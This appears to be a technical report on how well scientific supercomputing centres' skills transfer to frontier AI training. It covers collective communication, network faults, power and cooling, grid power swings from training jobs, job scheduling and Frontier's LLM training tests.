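Suppose that 1,024 GPUs each hold a 40-gigabyte gradient for a model with 10 billion parameters. A common method for adding up the gradients, the ring all-reduce, arranges the GPUs in a circle and cuts each gradient into 1,024 pieces of 39 megabytes. Each GPU passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After 1,023 passes, every GPU holds one finished piece of the total. Another 1,023 passes carry the finished pieces around the circle until every GPU has all of them.

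Each GPU therefore sends about 80 gigabytes. For p GPUs, a gradient of size m, links of speed B and a fixed delay a for each pass, the time is

T = 2(p − 1)a + 2m(p − 1)/(pB)

The table uses a delay of 5 microseconds, roughly what Araujo and colleagues measured between two servers under the same switch. It also assumes that each step includes five seconds of computing and that the GPUs wait for the all-reduce to finish before starting the next step.

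| State of the network | Slowest link (gigabytes per second) | All-reduce | Whole step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All links healthy | 100 | 0.8 s | 5.8 s |
| One GPU loses one of eight planes | 87.5 | 0.9 s | 5.9 s |
| One GPU loses one of four planes | 75 | 1.1 s | 6.1 s |
| One link drops to a quarter of its speed | 25 | 3.2 s | 8.2 s |
| Every link as slow as a Frontier chip's share | 12.5 | 6.4 s | 11.4 s |

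A single link running at a quarter of its normal speed makes the step about 40% longer for all 1,024 GPUs, because every piece of the gradient has to pass through it. Real training software avoids some of this delay by sending parts of the gradient while the GPUs are still computing, so a slow link adds little time unless sending takes longer than the computing it overlaps with.

During an OpenAI training run on 50,000 GPUs, one optical transceiver, the part that converts electrical signals to light, kept cutting out on a bottom-layer switch. It served only three of the job's nodes, but the whole job ran about 25% slower for a minute, then recovered without a restart.

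The delays add only about 10 milliseconds to the 0.8 seconds in this example. In a global sum of one number, they account for almost all the time, and going around the ring would still take 10 milliseconds. Simulations usually avoid this with methods such as recursive doubling, in which each processor swaps subtotals with a neighbour, then with a processor two places away, then four, and so on. With 1,024 processors, the sum takes ten rounds, or about 50 microseconds.

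### Methods that AI took from scientific computing

Most supercomputer programs communicate through MPI (the Message Passing Interface), a 1990s standard that includes collectives. The main libraries for GPU collectives, Nvidia's NCCL and AMD's RCCL, provide many of the same operations. In 2017 engineers at the Chinese company Baidu took the ring all-reduce from scientific computing and used it to train neural networks.

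*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a later case at Meta. As Meta's engineers prepared to train the Llama 4 models, NCCL had only the ring algorithm for all-gathers and reduce-scatters, which was too slow over long distances. They adopted recursive doubling and other methods that Thakur and colleagues had described in 2005 and that CPU supercomputers already used widely. They also followed the MPI-2 standard for remote memory access, which lets one processor write directly into another's memory. Min Si and Pavan Balaji had both worked at Argonne on MPICH, the MPI library that Aurora uses.

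Network hardware has a similar history. Many AI clusters use InfiniBand's form of remote memory access over Ethernet, through a protocol called RoCE. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ultra Ethernet, a newer standard, combines methods from scientific computing with congestion control from commercial data centres. Its message format borrows heavily from Portals 4, an interface developed at Sandia National Laboratories, and OpenAI and Microsoft's MRC uses several of Ultra Ethernet's techniques. Ultra Ethernet still has separate profiles for scientific computing and AI, because MPI programs need message-matching methods that AI libraries don't.

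With in-network reduction, the network hardware adds numbers as they pass through, so the processors have less to send. Aurora's network cards support this for small sums, and Nvidia's InfiniBand switches can do it for large gradients.

Scientists also knew early on how much small random delays can slow thousands of processors that have to wait for one another. Araujo and colleagues trace the idea to a 2003 paper by Petrini, Kerbyson and Pakin on ASCI Q, a supercomputer with 8,192 processors. Torsten Hoefler, who led a 2010 study of the same problem, co-wrote the MRC and Ultra Ethernet papers. As with fault tolerance, the known cases involve researchers, not operations staff.

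### Faults and congestion are much the same work

*ClusterRCA* (2025) sorts network failures on scientific clusters into faulty network cards, weak links and broken flow control, the mechanism that stops senders from overwhelming receivers. AI clusters have all three. According to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), link failures made up 30% of hardware faults on DeepSeek's cluster, excluding one type of GPU error. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that at Alibaba, 0.057% of the links between servers and switches failed each month. At that rate, a cluster with 100,000 such links would have almost two failures a day.

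Engineers look for bad links in similar ways on both kinds of machine. Ibeid and colleagues test Aurora from the bottom up, starting with single nodes and moving on to switches, cabinets and the whole system. In one test, 9,658 nodes all sent data to one another at a combined 229 terabytes per second. That is about 3 gigabytes per second for each network card, which can send 25. The limited bandwidth between cabinets explains only part of the gap.

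At OpenAI, software on every node sends test packets through the network, so that each link is tested every millisecond. If packets return from the bottom layer of switches but not from the layer above, the fault is between the two layers.

Engineers can respond to faults differently on the two kinds of network, so someone trained on Slingshot would have to learn which faults to ignore on an AI cluster. On Aurora, when a network card's link drops out, it takes three to five seconds to come back, and automatic checks after each job take the affected node offline. Engineers also remove suspect links before large benchmark runs, because those links could stall the program. OpenAI leaves unreliable links between switch layers in service and repairs them when convenient, because MRC routes around them within tens of microseconds. During a job on 75,000 GPUs, upper-layer switches had to be rebooted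 four times. In the one case that Araujo and colleagues describe in detail, the job slowed briefly when the switch failed, but the reboot had no effect on it.

AI clusters also have far more optical cables than supercomputers. Khashab and colleagues put the number at hundreds of thousands in the largest clusters, and report that dust from construction work can get into the connectors and cause faults. Aurora's engineers have seen similar faults, but on far fewer cables.

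Diagnosing congestion can be slow even with the manufacturer's help. The Pawsey supercomputing centre in Australia kept a public log of Slingshot problems on Setonix, a smaller machine, from at least November 2025. At one point HPE's engineers could not explain the errors. They restarted switches and changed network settings, and in late January 2026 concluded that flow control had been turned off on the storage system. Slides from CUG, a Cray user group, describe more than 90 Slingshot metrics and over 300 types of event, and list the amount of manual work among customers' complaints.

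### Tuning collectives is a separate skill

In 2025, nearly three years after Frontier first topped the world ranking, its standard libraries still handled training collectives badly. Singh and colleagues found that Frontier's MPI library, Cray-MPICH, used one of a node's four network cards for all writes and another for all reads, and did the additions on the CPU. RCCL used all four cards but offered only the ring algorithm for all-gathers and reduce-scatters. On 2,048 GPU chips, a ring takes 2,047 steps, while recursive doubling takes 11.

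The researchers wrote a replacement for RCCL, AMD's communication library, that uses MPI between nodes and RCCL only inside them. On 2,048 of Frontier's chips, it was up to 168 times faster than RCCL alone for reduce-scatters, 33 times for all-gathers and 10 times for all-reduces. Training ran up to 4.9 times faster. These are the best cases, and the gains depend on message size, but Frontier's network could clearly do much more than its users were getting from it. The researchers came from universities and used well-known methods.

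MPI is still better for some jobs. *Inter-APU Communication on AMD MI300A Systems via Infinity Fabric* (2025) tested the MI300A, El Capitan's processor, and found MPI faster than RCCL for messages up to 4 kilobytes. Above that size, RCCL's collectives had 5 to 38 times lower latency than MPI's. The tests covered only the four processors inside one node.

The best settings also depend on the layout of the machine. Singh and colleagues didn't match their collectives to Frontier's cabinets, because adaptive routing spreads the traffic. Meta had to account for layout because its cluster for Llama 4 covered several buildings, and messages between buildings took 30 times as long as messages within a rack. Si and colleagues therefore set a different limit on unacknowledged data for each distance, and their job scheduler placed GPUs that often exchange data close together. They also ran recursive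 doubling with the most distant partners first. The amount of data doubles with every round of an all-gather, so this order sends the least data over the longest links. These and other changes, such as removing unnecessary copying, shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12%.

Scientific centres could practise much of this during a training pause, because tuning collectives takes many GPUs but very little arithmetic. The all-reduce in the example above needs about 10¹³ additions. Engineers could repeat it continuously for about 2,500 years before reaching the illustrative cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The timing of a full training step, in which several collectives compete for the same links while the GPUs compute, would be the hardest part to rehearse.

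## Does powering and cooling a supercomputer prepare a team for an AI data centre?

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the staff who supply power to a supercomputer hall also have to remove about as many megawatts (MW) of heat. The five exascale machines draw between 16 and 42 MW when they run Linpack. The largest AI sites have passed 1,000 MW, and some of their hardest problems barely arise at the smaller scale.

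### Cooling and power distribution at Frontier

Frontier's cooling plant has three loops of water that pass heat to one another without mixing. *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (Brewer, Wojda and colleagues, 2024) describes the plant in detail and presents a computer model of all of it. In the first loop, water flows through cold plates, which are metal blocks that sit on the processors. The warmed water then goes to one of 25 cooling units, each serving up to three racks, and passes its heat to the second loop. The second loop carries about 21,000 litres a minute to five large heat exchangers, where a third loop picks up the heat and takes it to cooling towers outdoors. At that flow, 20 MW of heat warms the water in the second loop by about 14 °C.

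Fairly warm water can cool the chips, so the plant relies on pumps, fans and cooling towers and needs little refrigeration. Cooling and other overheads add only about 10% to the computers' power use, according to *Power-Aware Scheduling for Multi-Center HPC Electricity Cost Optimization* (2025). The second loop has four branches, and operators keep one in reserve, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

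Control software turns pumps and towers on and off as the load changes. A disturbance at one cooling unit changes the flow through its valve, and the rest of the plant then has to adjust. Brewer and colleagues asked Oak Ridge's engineers what they wanted from a model, and the engineers mentioned growths in the coolant that can block the flow to particular nodes, and chips that slow down because they are too hot. Staff watch temperature, pressure and flow to find such faults and to help spot leaks and failing pumps.

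Rectifiers convert the alternating current supplied to each rack into direct current at 380 volts, and a second set of converters steps it down to 48 volts. Each group of eight blades (trays that hold two nodes each) shares four rectifiers, so the nodes keep running if one rectifier fails. Brewer and colleagues estimate that these conversions waste 1.14 MW on average, which costs about $900,000 a year.

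Most of the work of powering and cooling a supercomputer would be familiar in an AI data centre. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. Each GPU can draw 1.2 kilowatts, so it needs liquid cooling, but Meta put the cluster in standard air-cooled buildings with no cooling water. Two extra racks beside each GPU rack use air to cool the liquid. An engineer from Frontier, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge, would recognise the cold plates but find less plumbing in the building.

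Both teams also check their estimates against measurements. The Oak Ridge model came within 5% of Frontier's actual power draw when the machine was idle, running Linpack and at its peak. Meta's engineers found that the power meters in the racks read too high. They compared the meters with an oscilloscope and with sensors further up the line, then worked out a correction.

### Why a large job makes the power jump

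Frontier drew 7.4 MW when idle, 21.3 MW during the main phase of Linpack and 27.4 MW at its peak. Running Linpack on an idle machine therefore adds about 14 MW. In March 2023, Frontier's compute nodes drew between about 2 MW and more than 20 MW. Most of them were presumably switched off at the low point, since 2 MW is well below the idle figure.

Frontier's power draw is smoother on ordinary days, when it completes roughly 1,600 jobs averaging 268 nodes each. The jobs compute and wait at different times, so the rises and falls in their power use should largely cancel out. A simulation that fills the machine would be more like a training run, because all its nodes would stop computing at the same time to write a checkpoint.

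During AI training, all the GPUs work in step for weeks or months, computing at nearly full power and then dropping close to idle while they exchange gradients. An H100's power falls by 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026). In their example, a 50,000-GPU job draws 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. A fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 MW a minute, so it would need one and a half to three minutes to follow a change that the GPUs make every few seconds.

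The frequency of a swing in power demand can do more damage than its size. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues found that the swings in a large training job were strongest between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. Long transmission lines have natural oscillations slower than one cycle a second, and neighbouring generators can oscillate against each other at 1 to 2.5 cycles a second. Small, repeated changes in load at one of these frequencies can build up a large oscillation. In January 2019 a faulty power plant in Florida caused an oscillation of about 200 MW that stopped only when operators took the plant offline. It did no serious harm, but Choukse and colleagues warn that large training jobs could disturb the grid more strongly.

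Utilities have already recorded the power swings that AI training causes. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review of the evidence on how data centres affect the grid, describes how Dominion, the utility in Northern Virginia, saw power rise and fall about every 2.5 seconds. Its engineers first took this for an instability in the grid, but long-term measurements showed that it came from the computing work.

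Southern Company, another US utility, now limits swings in a site's power draw to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second. A training job that used all of Frontier could cause swings of up to 20 MW, the difference between the machine's idle and peak draw. A scientific centre that trained one very large model might therefore have to control such swings too, though on a much smaller scale than an AI data centre.

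### How operators smooth the swings

The quickest fix is to keep the GPUs busy with filler arithmetic while the training job waits. Meta's version runs all the time. When a filler instruction takes longer than usual, the software treats this as a sign that training needs the same circuits and lets training use them. Ardestani and colleagues report that it removed the training pulses on a cluster spread over the whole site and slowed training by less than 3%. The filler can draw nearly 800 watts on each GPU. If all 83,000 GPUs ran it at once, they would use about 66 MW, more than LineShine draws for Linpack.

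Other companies' software starts the filler only when a GPU goes idle, so it must detect idleness within milliseconds. Microsoft's software checks the GPU's activity counters every millisecond, which ties up a considerable number of CPU cores. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes repeatedly sending a tiny task to the GPU and timing it. If the task comes back quickly, the GPU is idle. Each reading combines about 100 of these tasks and takes at most 2.5 milliseconds, and the software can act after two readings.

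Filler work wastes electricity and depends on software that can fail. Newer Nvidia GPUs can limit how quickly their power draw rises or falls and can keep it above a set minimum, though maintaining that minimum also wastes energy. Nvidia's GB300 racks add capacitors that cover dips of up to 60 milliseconds.

Batteries can store the energy instead of wasting it. EasyRider, a system Jensen and colleagues built at Stanford, sits between the rack and the building's supply. Capacitors and inductors absorb changes shorter than about 50 milliseconds, and a battery covers the longer ones, so an 80% drop in the rack's power reaches the grid as a decline over 30 seconds or more. The prototype handles 10 kilowatts, about a fifth of the power Meta allots to one of its racks.

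Power caps deal with a slower problem, a circuit that stays overloaded. A main switchboard at Meta can trip after 60 seconds at 15% over its limit. When power averaged over seven seconds reaches 97% of the limit, Meta's software lowers the cap on all the GPUs that the switchboard feeds. Capping only a few would slow the whole training job, because the others would wait for them. If a server loses contact with the controller, it returns to a safe cap by itself.

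Power caps also let a site fit in more GPUs. Meta calculated that capping GPUs at 960 watts instead of the full 1,200 would allow about 86,000 GPUs on the same supply instead of 74,000 and raise total training speed by about 11%. After measuring the real load, engineers raised the cap to 1,020 watts. Supercomputing centres have worked under fixed power budgets for longer. An exascale computer with the efficiency of Jaguar, Oak Ridge's leading machine in 2009, would have needed about 3,000 MW. Frontier needed 19 MW per exaflop/s.

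Filler work belongs partly to the facility and partly to the training job. Oracle's engineers describe a facilities engineer who sees a jagged power trace and asks whose job is causing it. The equivalent engineer at a scientific centre may know the pumps and transformers well but never have had to ask a user to change a program because its power draw swung too fast.

### Backup power and the grid

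Lockwood, who worked at a US government supercomputing centre and then at Microsoft, compares scientific and cloud data centres in *Lessons learned from three years in cloud supercomputing*. A 10 MW cloud data centre has at least 10 MW of diesel generators, as well as batteries. Scientific centres have very little backup power, because a simulation can restart from its last checkpoint after a power cut. Data centres built for AI have less backup power than cloud centres but, according to Lockwood, much more than a typical scientific site.

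Backup equipment can itself disturb the grid. Cloud sites usually have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which switches the computers to batteries when the grid voltage dips, then to generators if the problem continues. In July 2024, a single power line fault in Northern Virginia caused about 1,500 MW of data centres to switch to backup and stay off the grid for hours. In July 2026, after another single fault, about 3,800 MW switched, roughly 90 times LineShine's draw. According to Cheerla, the first sites to disconnect raised the grid's voltage, which caused more sites to disconnect.

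Many sites count voltage dips and switch to backup generators at the third. They typically cannot return to grid power until the generators have run for a minimum of 20 to 30 minutes. Grid operators are writing new rules, most of which require recovery within half a second to three seconds. Australia's rule, in force since 12 November 2026, covers certain electronically controlled loads above 30 MW, a size that two of the exascale machines exceed. The trade magazine POWER (2026) reported that US federal regulators ordered mandatory reliability standards for data centres in July.

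To show that they comply, operators usually submit a computer model of their site. Cheerla found no model in 160 documents that had correctly predicted a measured disturbance without first being adjusted to fit it. AI power specialists are still learning this part of the job, so scientific supercomputing staff would not be far behind.

Supercomputing centres have to deal with a utility. Many utilities compare planned and actual use every 5 to 15 minutes and may charge for the difference. Most of the largest customers of Sacramento's public utility, SMUD, have peaked at around 20 MW, and requests above 50 MW may need a new substation, according to SMUD's *Large electrical load projects*. Frontier would be among the biggest customers of a utility like that, but the utility would still have experience with loads of that size.

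### From tens of megawatts to thousands

In January 2019, the AI-capable supercomputer with the highest power demand was Summit, a government machine at Oak Ridge that needed 13 MW. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which needed an estimated 300 MW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) calculates that the leading machines' power demand doubled every year over that period.

Heffernan's *Musk and Colossus* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has since put the Colossus campus at 1,290 MW for the computing equipment alone. Musk's SpaceX now owns the campus and has also asked for up to 6,000 MW in Arizona, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026).

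| Site | Power (MW) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 27 | Measured peak |
| LineShine | 42 | Linpack run |
| Meta's GB200 cluster | 150 | Planned supply |
| Colossus, September 2026 | 1,290 | Outside estimate, computing equipment only |
| SpaceX's Arizona proposal | 6,000 | Developer's request |

Large AI sites are divided into buildings. Lockwood puts each building on the big cloud campuses at 30 to 50 MW, and Meta's 150 MW site has five buildings of about 30 MW each. One such building draws about as much power as El Capitan or Aurora, so a team that runs an exascale machine already works at that scale, and its experience with pumps, rectifiers and overheated chips would apply directly.

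The campus as a whole needs skills that the supercomputing team has had no reason to learn, beginning with generating power. A scientific centre that buys 30 MW from its utility has no power plant to operate. Dozens of temporary gas turbines supply the expansion of Colossus, and *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney) describes the resulting fights over permits and pollution. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* that Anthropic took over orders for 1,700 MW of gas generators in a $3.4 billion deal. Google is pairing a Texas data centre with more than 1,000 MW of wind, solar, gas and storage.

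Grid connections at this size are also slow and uncertain. Musk said on 29 November that a new link would add almost 1,000 MW to Colossus 2, part of the same complex. The utility had not confirmed any figure, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), and the last approval on record was for more than 100 MW. SpaceX says the Arizona site involves $3.6 billion of grid upgrades.

The other difference is how much is built at once. A supercomputing centre installs a new flagship every few years, while *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports 3,600 MW under construction for SpaceX alone, across several sites. Managing that many electricians, transformers and deliveries is a separate skill.

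A training pause would not necessarily interrupt that trade. AI companies would still need data centres to run their existing models, so their builders and generator crews could keep working. A pause would be more likely to interrupt work on controlling power swings. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), running finished models does not produce the same swings as training them. The industry first noticed the problem in 2023, so few people have much experience of it. Engineers could still practise on a synthetic job that alternates between heavy arithmetic and pauses, as Oracle did to demonstrate its software. Such a job trains no model and could run on any cluster with enough GPUs, including El Capitan.

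## How does scheduling thousands of scientific jobs differ from running one long training job?

Scheduling is daily work at a scientific centre because many people want the same machine at once. Borch, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-enabled Workflow for Understanding and Evolving HPC Scheduling Practices*, counted more than 1,000 people who submitted jobs to the Frontier supercomputer between April 2023 and the end of 2024. A frontier AI training run, by contrast, has one owner, who holds the nodes for weeks.

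### How Slurm and Flux place jobs

A user requests a number of nodes for a set time, and the job waits in a queue until the scheduler can supply them. Users of Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer, submitted about 80,000 jobs in one week of October 2025, according to *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (2026). Slurm, the most common scheduler, began at Livermore and runs on roughly half of the TOP500 machines, according to *Workload Schedulers* (2025). Frontier also uses Slurm.

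Slurm first ranks the waiting jobs. *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026) lists the settings at a French physics centre, where a job can get up to 1,500 points for time spent waiting and up to 1,000 if its owner has used little computing time lately. The waiting points build up over four days, so a new job from the lightest user ranks equally with one that the heaviest user submitted two days and 16 hours earlier. Slurm then chooses the nodes. It can order them so that neighbours in the list are also close on the network, and give each job the smallest free block of consecutive nodes that fits.

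People who submit many jobs at once mostly delay their own work. For more than 40% of jobs on Jean Zay, position within such a burst determined the waiting time. On Frontier, only four of a user's jobs can compete for nodes at a time.

Livermore chose Flux as the main scheduler for El Capitan, according to *The Flux Operator* (2023). Flux represents the machine as a graph of connected parts and nests schedulers inside one another. A parent scheduler grants a set of nodes to a child scheduler, which alone decides what runs on them. A user with 1,000 nodes can therefore launch a million small tasks without burdening the scheduler that serves everyone else. Nested Flux schedulers have started nearly 800 jobs a second, according to *A Contention-Free Model for Converged Kubernetes on HPC* (2024). But in 2024, Flux could not change a running job's set of nodes, so it could not replace a failed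 node while the job ran.

### Backfilling

A job that needs the whole machine cannot start until every other job has finished. Nodes that free up early sit idle unless the scheduler backfills them with jobs due to finish before the large job starts.

Suppose a machine has 100 nodes. Job A is using 60 of them and has four hours of its requested time left. Jobs B, C and D are waiting, in that order.

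| Job | Nodes | Hours requested | Start in strict order | Start with backfilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 4 left | Running | Running |
| B | 100 | 6 | Hour 4 | Hour 4 |
| C | 20 | 3 | Hour 10 | Now |
| D | 20 | 5 | Hour 10 | Hour 10 |

If the jobs run in strict order, 40 nodes sit idle for four hours, which wastes 160 node-hours. With backfilling, C starts at once because it will finish by hour 3, and the waste falls to 100 node-hours. D has to wait because it could run until hour 5 and delay B.

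The scheduler plans with requested times because it can't predict how long each job will actually run, and Frontier's jobs ran for an average of 46% of the time they requested. If D needed only 2.3 of its five hours, it would have fitted in the gap. Early finishes can also cause backfilling to delay a job. If A ends at hour 2, B could start then on an otherwise empty machine, but C still holds 20 nodes until hour 3. B therefore starts an hour later than it would have without backfilling, though still earlier than planned.

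Users have good reason to request more time than their jobs need, because Slurm kills a job that exceeds its time limit. Borch and colleagues found that backfilled jobs were especially likely to end early, and they suggest using AI to predict run times when users submit jobs.

### Frontier's job mix

The US Department of Energy requires a large share of Frontier's time to go to large jobs. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) ranks jobs mainly by how long they have waited, and it credits large jobs with extra waiting time.

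| Nodes requested | Share of the machine | Longest run | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,645–9,472 | 60% or more | 12 hours | 8 days |
| 1,882–5,644 | 20–60% | 12 hours | 4 days |
| 184–1,881 | 2–20% | 12 hours | None |
| 92–183 | 1–2% | 6 hours | None |
| 1–91 | Under 1% | 2 hours | None |

A 6,000-node job submitted today has the same priority as a 1,000-node job that has waited eight days. Small jobs have short time limits, which makes them easy to fit into gaps in the schedule. A separate queue allows 24-hour runs on at most 64 nodes.

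In its review of 2024, OLCF counts any job that uses at least 20% of the nodes as a "capability" job. These jobs took 57.55% of the node-hours, down from 79.08% in 2023 but above the target of 35%.

Few jobs were that large. The 331,640 jobs in the study by Graziani and colleagues came from two programmes that used 62.2 million node-hours in 2024, so the average job used at most 188 node-hours. This is a tighter limit than the 250 implied by the machine's total capacity. Capability jobs used about 34.4 million of the 62.2 million node-hours. Each runs on at least 1,882 nodes, so at most 18,300 of them, or 5.5% of all the jobs, can have lasted an hour or more.

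A job on 20% of the nodes leaves most of the machine free for other people. If every capability job had filled all of Frontier, together they would have occupied it for about half the year. Many were surely much smaller, so single jobs must have filled the machine for well under half the year. insideHPC's *Frontier supercomputer* (2023) describes a nuclear reactor simulation on 8,192 nodes, 86% of the machine. The outlet knew of no earlier job on that scale apart from the Linpack run.

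Managing this mix takes judgement as well as software. Jobs from projects that have exceeded their allocation normally drop down the queue, as if submitted 30 days later. In October 2024 the facility suspended that penalty for projects in its largest programme that were less than 25% over, to make sure the programme received all its promised hours.

### A job that lasts three weeks

Microsoft AI pre-trained MAI-Base-1, the base for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, on 8,192 Nvidia GB200 GPUs (Microsoft AI, 2026). Lockwood's *MAI-1* calculates from the company's figures that the run lasted about 510 hours. The run used more than 5,000 times as many GPU-hours as the average Frontier job. Under Frontier's 12-hour limit, it would have needed 43 jobs in a row, each waiting in the queue.

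Microsoft used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and deliberately left the other eight idle to cover failures. At that ratio, the run's 128 racks held 1,024 spare GPUs, or 11% of the total, about twice the reserve that the Delta simulations suggested. On Frontier, by contrast, an idle node is lost capacity, and OLCF kept 86.66% of the available node-hours in use in 2024.

Spare worker processes were already running, so when something failed, they took over inside the same job. The job then loaded the last checkpoint and repeated the steps since. Microsoft had built its software so that repeating a step always gave the same result, down to the last bit. Engineers could therefore compare the repeated steps with the originals to confirm that the restart had worked.

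Even so, the job lost 51 of its 510 hours. It was stopped for 14 hours and spent 6.5 repeating work. It lost another 18 to running below full speed because of checkpoints, network trouble, memory shortages and faulty hardware. A scheduler could not have recovered those 18 hours by rearranging jobs, because there was only one job.

### Kubernetes, Kueue and Ray

Microsoft's job ran on Kubernetes, which began outside scientific computing. Kubernetes manages containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. It starts them in groups called pods on suitable servers and replaces pods that fail, which suits services that have to stay up, such as websites.

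Kubernetes alone is a poor fit for large training jobs, which need all their nodes at once. If two jobs each hold half of a cluster and wait for the rest, neither can ever start. *A Contention-Free Model for Converged Kubernetes on HPC* describes this deadlock in Mesos, an older cluster manager. Kueue, an add-on for Kubernetes, avoids it by waiting to create a job's pods until the cluster has capacity for all of them. It also enforces quotas and shares capacity among teams.

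Ray, a separate framework, runs the job. In Lockwood's account, the user submits a training script with a list of the resources it needs, and Kueue holds it until they are free. Kubernetes then starts a group of pods, and a head pod launches Ray workers on the others. If a node fails, Ray restarts its worker on a spare node without ending the job. In the usual Slurm setup, one node failure ends the whole job.

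For this reason, Lockwood considers Kubernetes better than Slurm for training. But the advantage comes mostly from Ray, which engineers can also run inside a Slurm job.

Lockwood also rejects the idea that AI companies use Kubernetes and scientists use Slurm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI train with Kubernetes, but Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, trains with Slurm and uses Kubernetes to serve its models. Slurm makes little sense for serving because a public service has no planned end, so a company that wants one system for everything has a reason to choose Kubernetes. Habit also matters. Lockwood thinks Anthropic probably uses Kubernetes because its founders came from OpenAI. The cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius sell a Slurm interface that runs on top of Kubernetes.

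Later stages of training involve several programs running at once. In Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job, in which a model improves by trial and error, 4,096 GPUs generated answers while 768 others updated the model. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes a similar split, with Ray coordinating the two groups. Scientific centres run comparable workloads. *Overcoming Orchestration Bottlenecks at Exascale* (2026) presents a tool that runs large collections of simulation and AI tasks inside one allocation. The tool kept GPUs much busier when it chose where to send each task during the run than when it divided the tasks evenly.

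### Which scheduling skills carry over

Frontier and Meta's AI research clusters both use Slurm, so a Frontier administrator could run it on an AI cluster with little retraining. Sharing an AI research cluster among teams would also be familiar. According to *Evaluating Kubernetes Performance for GenAI Inference* (2026), Kueue, a job-queueing system for Kubernetes, addresses job admission delays, fragmented capacity, and fairness between teams, all of which Frontier's staff already deal with. The Oak Ridge facility also runs some Kubernetes, though for the software that manages its user accounts and projects.

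Knowledge of queues can help with training too. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training one language model across three sites that all use Slurm, without special permissions. The software queries each site's scheduler for when jobs of various sizes would start. It shortens the estimated waits, because most jobs end early, and sends work to the site expected to be free soonest. A job that starts late delays the training but loses no work.

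Keeping one job running is much less familiar work. On Frontier, users are mostly responsible for recovering from failures. They write the checkpoints, and a crashed job usually goes back to the queue while the scheduler gives its nodes to another job. This keeps the machine busy but would badly disrupt a training run. A job that hangs holds its nodes until someone kills it, and Graziani and colleagues would like the scheduler to detect such jobs. The facility's 2024 targets were for Frontier to be available 85% of the time and for capability jobs to use 35% of the node-hours. It could have met both even if many individual jobs had crashed that year.

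The 12-hour limit would be easy to change. It is a setting, users can already request exceptions, and Slurm would allow one job to hold Frontier for a month if staff were willing to shut out other users. Staff would still have to learn fast recovery, but Kueue and Ray are open source, so a centre could practise with them on a few dozen nodes during a pause.

Some of the work appears only at scale. Microsoft's engineers rewrote parts of PyTorch's checkpointing software, cutting save time by more than a factor of ten. They also replaced PyTorch's standard method for coordinating thousands of processes with their own. A team that had practised on a few dozen nodes would probably not discover the need for either change until it tried a full-sized run.

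## Have scientific supercomputing centres trained large language models?

Several scientific supercomputing centres have trained large language models, and the records of those runs are the most direct evidence of how much supercomputing practice carries over to AI training. The largest finished run, on a Swiss machine in 2025, used up to 4,096 accelerators. A widely reported demonstration on Frontier in 2023 was much shorter and did not produce a working model.

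### Oak Ridge's tests on Frontier

In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023) tested models with 22 billion, 175 billion and 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to find out how fast Frontier could train them and which settings worked best.

The team first had to adapt its training framework, Megatron-DeepSpeed, to run on Frontier. The framework is built for Nvidia GPUs, but Frontier uses AMD GPUs. The team used a conversion tool to translate the Nvidia-specific code. Some parts of the framework normally compile while a job runs, but this failed on AMD's software, so the team compiled them in advance. AMD's developers helped with AMD versions of the Nvidia libraries that the framework needs.

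A trillion-parameter model takes at least 14 terabytes of memory to train, and each of Frontier's GPU chips has 64 gigabytes. The team therefore split every layer into eight pieces, one for each chip in a node. The chips have to add up partial results after every layer, which is only practical over the fast links inside a node. The team also divided the layers among 64 nodes, which passed small batches of text from one to the next like an assembly line. The largest test ran six copies of the model, each on 64 nodes.

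| Model | Speed per chip (trillion FLOP per second) | Share of peak speed | Most chips in the scaling test | Strong-scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 billion | 73.5 | 38.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 175 billion | 69.2 | 36.1% | 1,024 | 89.9% |
| 1 trillion | 61.2 | 32.0% | 3,072 | 87.05% |

Strong-scaling efficiency measures how much of its speed each chip keeps when more chips share a fixed amount of work. Dash and colleagues count each of the two chips in an accelerator as a GPU, so their 3,072 GPUs are 1,536 accelerators, or about 4% of the machine.

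The tests lasted only ten iterations and less than two hours, according to Dash's slides, *Distributed Training of LLMs on Frontier*. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Going big* puts the training data at about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a ten-thousandth of what a trillion-parameter model needs. At Frontier's measured failure rate, a two-hour job on 384 nodes has only a 1.5% chance of losing a node, so the tests gave the team almost no practice in fault tolerance.

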